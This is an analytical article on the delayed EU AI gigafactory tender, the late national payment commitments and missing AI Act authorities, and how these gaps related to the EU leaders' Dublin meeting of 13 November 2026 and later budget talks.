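Nine of the 27 member states had not signed the procurement agreement and had nothing to submit. Another five had chosen Lot 2, and EuroHPC did not move their date a second time, which suggests that it had their commitments or expected them soon. The other 13 were in Lot 1. Eight of these had offered only to contribute to a site in another country, so a missing letter from Latvia, for example, would matter only if the host was counting on Latvian money. Only the remaining five governments, those of the Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, France and Poland, could block a bid on their own.

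Therefore, probably between one and thirteen governments were late, with at most five of them able to make a bid ineligible. "Many" would be fair if the true figure were near the top of that range, but nothing published shows that it was. The count of sixteen countries without formally appointed AI authorities is much more reliable, because the Commission confirmed it.

A few national sums are public. France has promised €100 million. The Portugal Brief's *Portugal Has Until 12 November to File Its Sines Bid* (2026) put Portugal's offer at up to €200 million for computing time at Sines. Each sum is the minimum that the tender requires for a site of that size in phase 1. Even France could be among the late countries, because a public promise is not a formal commitment letter.

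EuroHPC had a practical reason to wait even if only one or two governments were late. It expected the seven gigafactories to be in at least seven countries, four of them with medium-sized sites. Lot 1 had five possible hosts for four places, so if it lost two, at least one place would probably stay empty. Lot 2 had five possible hosts for three places, so it could lose two and still fill them. This may be one reason why EuroHPC extended the deadline for Lot 1 but not for Lot 2, though it has not given that explanation.

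Closing Lot 1 on time would also have been hard on late countries. In its early guidance, EuroHPC JU considered it "too early" to plan any further gigafactory call under the current EU budget, which runs until the end of 2027. A country that missed this tender might have had to wait for the next budget, with no assurance of another call.

### Why the promises were slow

Affordability was probably not the main problem. Governments will buy computing time, and EuroHPC JU planned to pay operators at the end of each quarter for services already delivered. A government backing a medium-sized site with €100 million would pay about €20 million a year for five years, probably starting in 2028. But in the autumn of 2026 it needed the legal authority to promise that money.

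EuroHPC's explanation is plausible because most European governments take the next year's budget through parliament in the autumn. Many parliaments would still have been debating it on 1 October, and even on 22 October, but most should have voted by 24 December.

The European AI Forum warned of the problem in March in a letter to EuroHPC's governing board and the Commission. *Ensuring European Sovereignty in the AI Gigafactory Selection Process* (2026) called the tight timetable a significant challenge, above all for countries that had already adopted their 2026 budgets. The forum represents more than 3,000 AI companies, many of which would benefit from cheap computing power. It asked for governments to be allowed to pay in stages, and the final purchase contracts largely allowed this. Commitments were still late, which suggests that the difficulty was authorising the money rather than when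 it had to be paid.

The forum also expected trouble with the EU's pandemic recovery fund, which some governments hoped to use for their share. Any government that missed the fund's 31 August deadline would have had to pay its share from its ordinary budget as the October date approached. No government has publicly said that this happened.

The dispute over the EU budget for 2028 to 2034 is a weaker explanation for these delays. The firm commitments cover only phase 1, and the EU's contribution to that phase comes from the current budget. A finance ministry might hesitate to start a project whose expansion depends on EU money not yet agreed, but the dispute did not prevent it from signing a letter for phase 1.

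Governments had a fair amount of warning. The regulation took effect on 20 January 2026, more than eight months before 1 October, and the guidance urged them to start early. They could also promise money "up to" a maximum without knowing the final price. But EuroHPC did not present the sums for each type of site to industry until mid-June, about 15 weeks before 1 October, and those weeks included the summer break. Governments may have known the figures earlier through their seats on EuroHPC's board, but a ministry that waited for the public version had little time to get a multi-year promise approved.

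### České Radiokomunikace and the Czech bid

The best-documented example from Lot 1 is in the Czech Republic. České Radiokomunikace (CRA), which runs broadcasting networks and data centres, is building the country's largest data centre near Prague. If CRA wins the tender, it can expand the site into a gigafactory.

The Czech state has pledged to invest in the project, according to Sedlák, who does not give an amount. The minimum would be €100 million in phase 1, less anything other countries contributed. It is not public whether the Czech government sent its firm commitment by either October date.

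CRA had meanwhile found several partners. The computer company Bull plans to have new Nvidia servers built at a Foxconn factory in Pardubice, east of Prague, and is developing open-source software for them. Spain's Multiverse Computing may invest more than a billion crowns, or about €40 million. It and Germany's Polarise together want tens of megawatts of the gigafactory's capacity. That is a lot for the first phase, in which EuroHPC JU expects a medium-sized site to need roughly 15 to 30 megawatts. This suggests CRA had less trouble finding customers than some critics of the gigafactory plan would expect, although a signed agreement may fall well short of a firm purchase.

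Jan Kavalírek, the Czech government's former AI envoy, was the most outspoken critic of the delay. He now handles regulation and related matters for the gigafactory project at CRA. He told Lupa.cz that a strategic European tender needs predictability and clear rules, and that another unexpected postponement "simply does not look very professional". He argued that Europe should be investing heavily in AI infrastructure, not waiting for more and more paperwork.

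Kavalírek has seen the process from both sides, so his complaint deserves some weight, but he also had a direct commercial interest in the original date. With five possible host countries and four places in Lot 1, excluding one rival country could have nearly guaranteed CRA a place if its bid met the quality thresholds. The extension let late governments keep their countries in the competition.

Kavalírek's criticism of the delay also depends on the Czech government having been ready. If its letter was among those missing, CRA's bid would have been ineligible under the original timetable, and the delay would have saved it. The published evidence does not show whether the letter was missing.

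CRA spokeswoman Anna Tůmová confirmed to Novinky.cz that the company still wanted to compete for one of the seven sites despite the delay. The twelve extra weeks are probably easier for CRA than for most bidders because its data centre is already under construction. A consortium that needs the award before it can borrow money or order chips has more to lose.

### What the delay does to the timetable

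EuroHPC originally planned to choose the winners in early 2027 and gave them up to 18 months to start operating. The June slides from EuroHPC JU allowed about seven weeks for checking and evaluating the bids, with contracts to follow five to six months after the launch. If EuroHPC keeps to the same intervals, the new closing dates lead to the following estimates:

| Step | Original plan | Lot 2, large sites | Lot 1, medium-sized sites |
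|---|---|---|---|
| Bids due | 12 November 2026 | 3 December 2026 | 4 February 2027 |
| Evaluation complete | End of December 2026 | Late January 2027 | Late March 2027 |
| Contracts signed, at the latest | End of January 2027 | Late February 2027 | Late April 2027 |
| Sites open, at the latest | End of July 2028 | Late August 2028 | Late October 2028 |

The large sites could therefore stay close to the original plan. EuroHPC ranks the two lots separately, so it can choose the winners of Lot 2 without waiting for Lot 1. The medium-sized sites would miss the mid-2028 target by a few months if they used the full 18 months, but a consortium that has already started building could open sooner.

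The tender had opened at least seven months later than the Commission planned, a longer delay than the twelve weeks lost afterwards. National governments share the blame for the earlier delay because they spent months rewriting the regulation, but missing commitment letters had little to do with it. Sedlák's comparison with the faster pace of the United States, China and private investors in Europe applies more to the whole history of the plan than to the final extension.

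A third extension would be riskier because the EU's €1 billion for phase 1 comes from the budget that ends in December 2027. Signing contracts in April 2027 would leave about eight months, enough for one more short delay but not for another year-long delay like the one before the launch.

### The closing of Lot 2 on 3 December

Bidding for the large sites was due to close at 17:00 Luxembourg time on 3 December. As of 5 December there was no public account of how many bids EuroHPC had received or which countries they came from, and no sign that it had moved the date again.

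Under the EuroHPC JU specifications, bids are confidential, and EuroHPC will not release information about the award until it has written to the bidders. The lack of news therefore does not mean that the response was poor. Companies can announce their own bids, but the first official results are unlikely before late January 2027.

Portugal's Lot 2 bid, led by the state development bank, Banco Português de Fomento, is for a site at Sines with a port, undersea cables and a good power supply. The Portugal Brief reported in September that German investors were following the bid with interest, but that Markus Kemper of the Luso-German Chamber of Commerce named bureaucracy as their main concern. EuroHPC cannot evaluate the bid, however good the site is, if Lisbon did not send its firm commitment in time. The same condition applies to bids from Germany, Greece, Italy and Spain, whose governments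 did not get the extra nine weeks that EuroHPC gave to Lot 1 countries.

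## How the two gaps bore on the Dublin meeting of 13 November 2026

EuroHPC extended part of the gigafactory tender for the second time on 5 November, and POLITICO reported the sixteen unfinished appointments on 8 November. Both gaps were recent news when the 27 leaders met in Dublin five days later, but neither was the reason for the meeting. António Costa, the president of the European Council, had been planning a debate on AI since July, before the tender opened. According to Stratfor's *EU* (2026), a situation report of 22 July, he intended to hold it at one of the year's three remaining summits.

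### Three summits in Dublin

In his letter of 3 November, *Informal meeting of Heads of State or Government of 13 November 2026*, Costa (2026) invited the leaders to discuss artificial intelligence. He gave the rapid pace of AI development as the reason for a discussion at leaders' level, according to The Brussels Times' *EU leaders to meet in Dublin for AI summit next week* (2026). On X, he said the aims were to strengthen the EU's competitiveness and "AI sovereignty" and to contribute to international cooperation on AI governance. Sovereignty here means depending less on foreign companies for chips, computing power and advanced models.

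Dublin hosted two other summits that autumn, and reports sometimes blur them with this one.

| Date | Event | Who took part | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 October | International AI Summit | Political leaders, company heads, investors and academics | Future uses of AI |
| 12 November | European Political Community | About 50 leaders from inside and outside the EU | Security |
| 13 November | Informal meeting of EU leaders | The 27 leaders, Costa and Ursula von der Leyen | AI, and later also Ukraine |

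Ireland's enterprise department organised the October event. The Irish EU presidency's *International AI Summit* page presents it as the launch of a month of AI events that ended in Brussels on 17 November. Carolan reports that industry speakers dominated the October event and that no civil society organisation was on the agenda, so groups that wanted to talk about enforcement had no speaking slot.

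The European Political Community summit on 12 November included countries that the AI Act does not bind and have no part in the gigafactory tender. The Irish EU presidency's page *Meeting of the European Political Community (EPC)* describes the summit's purpose as informal discussion of security, stability and prosperity across the continent. EU leaders also take part in the EPC, but only the meeting on 13 November was limited to them, and so to the governments that had made the two commitments.

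### What was on the agenda

The leaders were to hear briefings from Arthur Mensch, the head of Mistral, and Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about the dangers of AI. According to Xinhua's *EU leaders meet in Dublin to discuss AI, Ukraine peace talks* (2026), Mensch would cover Europe's position in the global AI industry, and Hinton would cover safety, cybersecurity, employment and AI's wider effects on society.

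The discussion had two parts. The first was to cover how the EU could become a "leading and sovereign player" in AI, and the second was to cover the risks, safety and security of AI and Europe's role in governing the most advanced systems internationally.

The gigafactories belonged to the first part. A steering note, which prepares leaders for such a discussion, listed what Europe buys from outside: computing power, cloud services, chips, software and advanced models. EconoTimes' *EU Leaders Put Investment and AI Value Chains at Center* (2026) reports that, according to the note, European investors had yet to match some of the large, high-risk investments that foreign investors often make. The gigafactory tender, the EU's main attempt to change this, was late.

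Even if the gigafactories had been on time, they would have dealt with only some of the dependencies in the note. They would add computing power in Europe, but probably with American chips. *Dublin summits advance Europe's role in Ukraine talks, expose AI challenges* (Zhao, Zhang and Gao, 2026) cites a study by the Centre for European Policy Studies, a Brussels think tank, which warned that heavy reliance on foreign chip suppliers could create new dependencies. The study also found that many of the planned AI facilities were outside established centres of research and innovation.

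Mensch, who spoke to the leaders about Europe's position in the first session, had a business interest in the gigafactory plan because Mistral had been in talks to join a French bid. He was also one of the plan's harshest critics and had attacked its national structure.

The missing authorities were less relevant to the second part of the meeting, whose stated subject was the safety of advanced AI. The AI Office is responsible for the safety of general-purpose models, so a Croatian market surveillance authority could have done little about the risks that Hinton is best known for discussing.

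But the conversation went beyond its title, and according to EconoTimes the leaders also considered fundamental rights, children's rights, democratic processes and labour markets. National authorities matter a great deal for these subjects because they supervise employers, public bodies and the many smaller companies that build products on someone else's model. This part of the conversation was therefore the best opportunity for any leader who wanted to raise the sixteen unfinished appointments.

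### Did the leaders discuss either gap?

There is no evidence that the two gaps affected the meeting. The meeting was closed, so a leader may have mentioned the appointments or the tender without anyone reporting it. The public record consists mainly of the closing press conference, the European Council's summary and a few posts by individual leaders.

The Sofia Globe's *EU to mobilise billions of euro for AI Gigafactories, Europe’s tech sovereignty* (2026) quotes Costa as saying at the press conference that clear oversight of AI's risks is a precondition for public trust, and that "without trust, AI strategy cannot succeed". He added that the EU was the first region with a framework for governing AI and could use its experience to shape global standards. In the reported remarks, he did not mention that most EU governments had yet to finish appointing the bodies that provide much of this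 oversight.

Von der Leyen said that seven gigafactories were planned and that they would give start-ups the computing power to build the most advanced models. In her reported remarks, she did not mention the extended tender or the governments that had yet to give EuroHPC the payment commitments they owed.

Journalists linked the gigafactory delay to the meeting. On the morning of 13 November, Stanciuc called the stalled plan the "sharpest exhibit" for a debate about competitiveness. The next day, according to the summary by Zhao and colleagues, Le Monde reported that the plan remained stalled and that its future depended closely on the next EU budget. These judgments are reasonable, but they are not evidence of what the leaders discussed.

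| Statement | Who made it | Connection with the two gaps |
|---|---|---|
| The next EU budget will play a decisive role in funding AI | Costa | Affects the gigafactories' second phase |
| About €30 billion will go into seven gigafactories | Von der Leyen | Describes the plan, not the delay |
| Clear oversight is a condition of public trust | Costa | Covers the authorities' work, not the missing appointments |
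| The gigafactory plan has stalled over the budget | Stanciuc; Le Monde | A journalist's explanation of the delay |
| Late governments should stop accusing the EU of missing its chance | Sergey Lagodinsky | A critic's comment on both gaps, from outside the meeting |

"Stalled" is also a little too strong, because bidding for the three large sites was due to close less than three weeks after the leaders met. The budget dispute threatened public money for expanding the sites after 2027, but the late commitments concerned the first phase, for which the EU already had its share.

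### Lagodinsky's criticism

Lagodinsky, a German Green in the European Parliament, made the argument that best connects the two gaps to the Dublin meeting. National governments often complain that the EU is missing its chance in AI, but they were responsible for both the appointments and the promises to pay, and many had not finished these tasks. Lagodinsky concluded that those governments should put their own work in order before blaming Brussels.

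The facts support him on the appointments, since 16 of the 27 leaders at the meeting headed governments that had missed a legal deadline by more than 15 months. The evidence for his argument about the gigafactories is weaker, because EuroHPC never said how many governments were late, and the number could be as low as one.

The French president, Emmanuel Macron, is a useful test of Lagodinsky's point, although Lagodinsky is not known to have had him in mind. Xinhua's *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team* (2026) reports that after the meeting Macron called for more investment and faster decisions, and wrote that European AI companies should find computing power, capital and customers in Europe. He also announced that he and the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, would host a meeting of European technology leaders, called "Tech Creators", in Paris on 2 December.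 France and the Netherlands were probably among the ten countries with only provisional authorities. France had at least promised €100 million for a gigafactory, while the Netherlands had not signed the agreement that would have let it take part in the tender.

Despite their own governments' delays, a French or Dutch minister could still fairly complain that the Commission opened the gigafactory tender at least seven months after its own target date, or that the AI Office had only about 40 people to supervise the most advanced models. Lagodinsky's point is about who is entitled to complain, and it leaves open whether the complaints are correct. It also separates "the governments" from "the EU" too neatly, because the same governments, sitting in the Council, spent months rewriting the regulation behind the tender.

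### Three defences of the late governments

No leader appears to have answered Lagodinsky in public. EuroHPC defended the governments when it extended the tender, saying that budgets take time. This explains much of the gigafactory delay, though governments had known since January that they would have to commit money.

It explains much less about the authorities. Six governments had not chosen a regulator, which, unlike hiring AI specialists, does not require a budget. Austria and Belgium had each had a telecoms regulator in mind for a long time.

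A second defence is that the rules were changing. The Digital Omnibus, which postponed much of the authorities' future work and moved some of the rest to the AI Office, was still being negotiated in the first half of 2026. A ministry drafting a law that spring could reasonably have been unsure how many inspectors it would need.

The dates weaken this defence. The deadline passed in August 2025, months before the Commission proposed the amendments, and the amendments kept the duty to appoint authorities. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, notes that the European Parliament adopted the package in June 2026 and argues that the changes were "more cosmetic than real" and mainly bought time. Raposo was criticising the EU for failing to lighten the rules, but if the changes were that small, an authority appointed in 2025 would have kept most of its job. The new rules had also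 been settled for more than three months when the leaders met.

The third defence is that the meeting's format did not suit a review of the delays. The Irish EU presidency's *Informal meeting of EU Heads of State or Government* page says that the informal format was meant for open political discussion and strategic reflection. The Commission is responsible for checking whether countries comply with EU law, and leaders at an informal meeting do not adopt the written conclusions that could have set a new date for the appointments. It would have been unusual for Costa to open the first debate on AI by listing the countries that had missed their deadlines.

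This explains why the meeting did not produce a compliance plan, but not why nobody is known to have raised the subject. A prime minister can tell a digital ministry to finish its bill without formal conclusions, and a private conversation among leaders may be a better place to agree on that than a public session.

### The open letter on enforcement

Civil society groups raised the same issue with the leaders more directly in November, urging them in an open letter to back full enforcement of the AI Act, as Uuk reported on 24 November.

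Full enforcement would require action by both the Commission and national governments. Leaders do not direct the AI Office's investigations and should not decide whether it fines OpenAI, but each can make sure that their national authority has a legal basis, staff and money. Sixteen leaders had not yet provided the legal basis, so for them the request was mostly a reminder of an existing duty.

The request also resembled the one 31 organisations had sent to the EU's heads of state and government in September 2025. Most governments had still not passed an implementing law by June 2026, and the EU then postponed the high-risk rules. There was little reason to expect another letter to work better unless the Commission also became more willing to start infringement procedures.

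### What was said about safety

Most of the public statements on safety concerned action beyond the EU. Costa wanted the EU to be active in the G7, the G20 and the United Nations, where governments are debating global standards for AI. The day before, the European Parliament had adopted a non-binding resolution, by 405 votes to 133 with 60 abstentions, that called for an international agreement on technologies with implications for global security, modelled on nuclear non-proliferation.

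In September and early October, the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said the EU would keep seeking an international agreement on AI security despite American resistance, according to Uuk. The EU also backed a plan by Finland and Norway, which another 20 countries had joined, for an international organisation to monitor AI safety.

The unfinished appointments are awkward for Costa, who wants other countries to learn from the EU's framework. A sceptical government could reply that most EU members have not finished setting it up. For the most dangerous systems, though, foreign governments are more likely to judge the EU by how the AI Office handles OpenAI and Anthropic. By the time of the meeting, the office was questioning both companies about their safety incidents.

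National authorities matter more for another of the meeting's themes, the wider use of AI. Von der Leyen said that 37% of EU businesses had used AI in 2025, compared with 66% in Finland. She wanted adoption to speed up and had appointed Jim Snabe as special envoy for industrial AI, with a focus on five sectors. If adoption grows as she hopes, national authorities will have more organisations to supervise, and the gap in the late countries will widen.

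The leaders' summary also included a promise of further discussion. Costa said the EU would make AI's effects on society a central theme of its 2027 Social Summit. He did not announce a new date for the appointments or any help for countries that were behind.

### €30 billion and €500 billion

The €30 billion for gigafactories that von der Leyen mentioned was the Commission's estimate from July, and only €1 billion of it was firm EU money. The other large sum she mentioned was not a result of the meeting either.

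The €500 billion was a new estimate of what Europe needs, not a promise to spend. Reports differ slightly on what it covers. trend.at's *EU braucht 500 Milliarden Euro für KI-Wettbewerb* (2026), an Austrian agency report, links it to AI competitiveness, including more computing power and Europe's own leading models. The Sofia Globe and Xinhua describe it as the investment required for technological sovereignty more broadly. These reports do not give a period for the spending, so the figure is hard to compare with other sums. Even so, the full gigafactory plan would cover only 6% of the €500 billion, and the EU's firm share of that plan would cover only 0.2%.

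The money was to come from private investment and the next long-term EU budget. EconoTimes noted that the leaders' account did not specify how governments and private investors would share the cost. Von der Leyen promised "an ambitious proposal" on financing.

The meeting produced no new binding financial commitment, according to Zhao and colleagues. It could not have resolved the gigafactory delay in any case, because EuroHPC was waiting for formal letters from individual governments. A joint statement supporting gigafactories would not have made any bid eligible, and a leader whose government owed a letter could have had it sent without asking the other 26.

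### How far Ukraine displaced AI

On 3 November, Costa invited leaders to a meeting about AI. By 13 November, the European Council's page *Informal meeting of heads of state or government* (2026) listed the subjects as "AI and support for Ukraine". Stanciuc reported that Ukraine was added to the agenda after the American envoys Steve Witkoff and Jared Kushner flew to Dublin to meet the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky, who was there for the summit on 12 November.

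The change also brought a dispute among European governments over who should represent them in the peace talks. On the morning of 13 November, before the leaders met, Euronews' *Ukraine envoy row hijacks EU leaders’ first AI summit* (2026) predicted that this dispute would dominate the meeting.

The leaders held the AI discussion, and both guests, Mensch and Hinton, took part. Euronews' *EU leaders discuss how to boost Europe's AI industry* (2026) reported that afternoon that the leaders had talked with them about building an AI industry while developing the technology responsibly. Zhao and colleagues describe AI as the main topic on the Friday, although Ukraine was the main political focus of the two days overall.

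Ukraine did dominate the results. The one concrete agreement was that Europe's negotiating team would consist of the EU institutions, Britain, France, Germany, Italy and Poland. The news site EUobserver judged that even this largely formalised an existing arrangement. *EU leaders talk it out in Dublin* (2026), in The Irish Times, listed Europe's representation in the talks and Ukraine's finances as open questions, and its headline said the leaders had left "the big calls for another day".

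There is no published timetable of the discussion, so we can't tell how much time AI lost to the war. The war probably reduced the attention AI received more than it prevented decisions. An informal meeting would not have adopted conclusions on AI anyway, and nothing suggests that Costa had planned to raise the missing authorities and then ran out of time.

### The AI Board on 18 November

Five days later, officials from the same governments met at the AI Board, a setting much better suited to the first gap. The Board had been working on enforcement for months. Its meeting of 17 September covered enforcement priorities, recent AI incidents and cooperation on market surveillance, according to *Brussels Just Started Asking for Proof* (Brinsa, 2026). Brinsa, a commentator who writes for companies, compared the agenda to "the operating plan of a regulator already running a caseload".

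That description was premature for many countries. Each government sends a representative to the Board whether or not it has appointed an authority, so an official from Croatia can discuss cooperation between market surveillance authorities even though Croatia has none. When the governments compared their experience of market surveillance on 18 November, several probably had little to contribute.

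Under the rules the Board endorsed that day, an elected chair will serve for two years. Until then, the role had rotated with the six-month presidency. Without the change, Jean Carberry, who was chair in November, would have had only a few weeks left to press late governments. A chair with a two-year term can ask the same government the same question at meeting after meeting. This pressure is modest, but it is more regular than any that the Dublin meeting or the Commission's reminders had provided.

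The Board still cannot appoint an authority or take a government to court. Some countries, such as Denmark, were waiting for a parliamentary vote, which no EU body controls.

### The budget talks of 26 and 27 November

The dispute that journalists blamed for the stalled gigafactories is over the EU's long-term budget, which sets spending limits for seven years at a time. The next one runs from 2028 to 2034. It needs the European Parliament's consent and the agreement of all 27 governments, so any one country can hold up the money for everyone.

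Much of the argument over AI is about how much of this budget should go to competitiveness. The Commission has proposed a European Competitiveness Fund, which both Costa and the steering note said could be decisive for AI. Money for the fund has to come from larger national contributions or from cuts to other spending in the budget. A leader can therefore support gigafactories at the Dublin meeting and resist the fund in budget negotiations without changing position on AI.

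The leaders had their first chance to commit money to what they had discussed in Dublin at the formal European Council session on 26 and 27 November, but they did not agree on the budget. The session was also due to deal with Ukraine's financing needs for 2027 and beyond, which would also require a large amount of European money.

This left the gigafactories' second phase as uncertain as before. It gave governments no reason to withhold their commitment letters, which cover only the first phase, but it made the decision harder for private investors, who must judge whether a site will ever receive public money to grow.

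The Commission had also begun to follow up on the meeting. On 30 November NewsIreland.EU's *EU launches €500bn AI push as Dublin defends US tech* (2026) reported that the Commission had received a "blueprint" for closing the AI gap with the United States and China. This may have been the first part of the work on five industrial sectors, which von der Leyen had said would appear within two weeks of the meeting. Since others presented it to the Commission, it was probably not the financing proposal she had promised to make herself.

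The leaders are due to discuss AI again on 5 February 2027, at Alden Biesen in Belgium. Bidding for the medium-sized gigafactories closes the day before. A country's bid will be ineligible if its government has not sent its letter by then, and companies will have to submit their plans before they know what the leaders decide about the money for the second phase.
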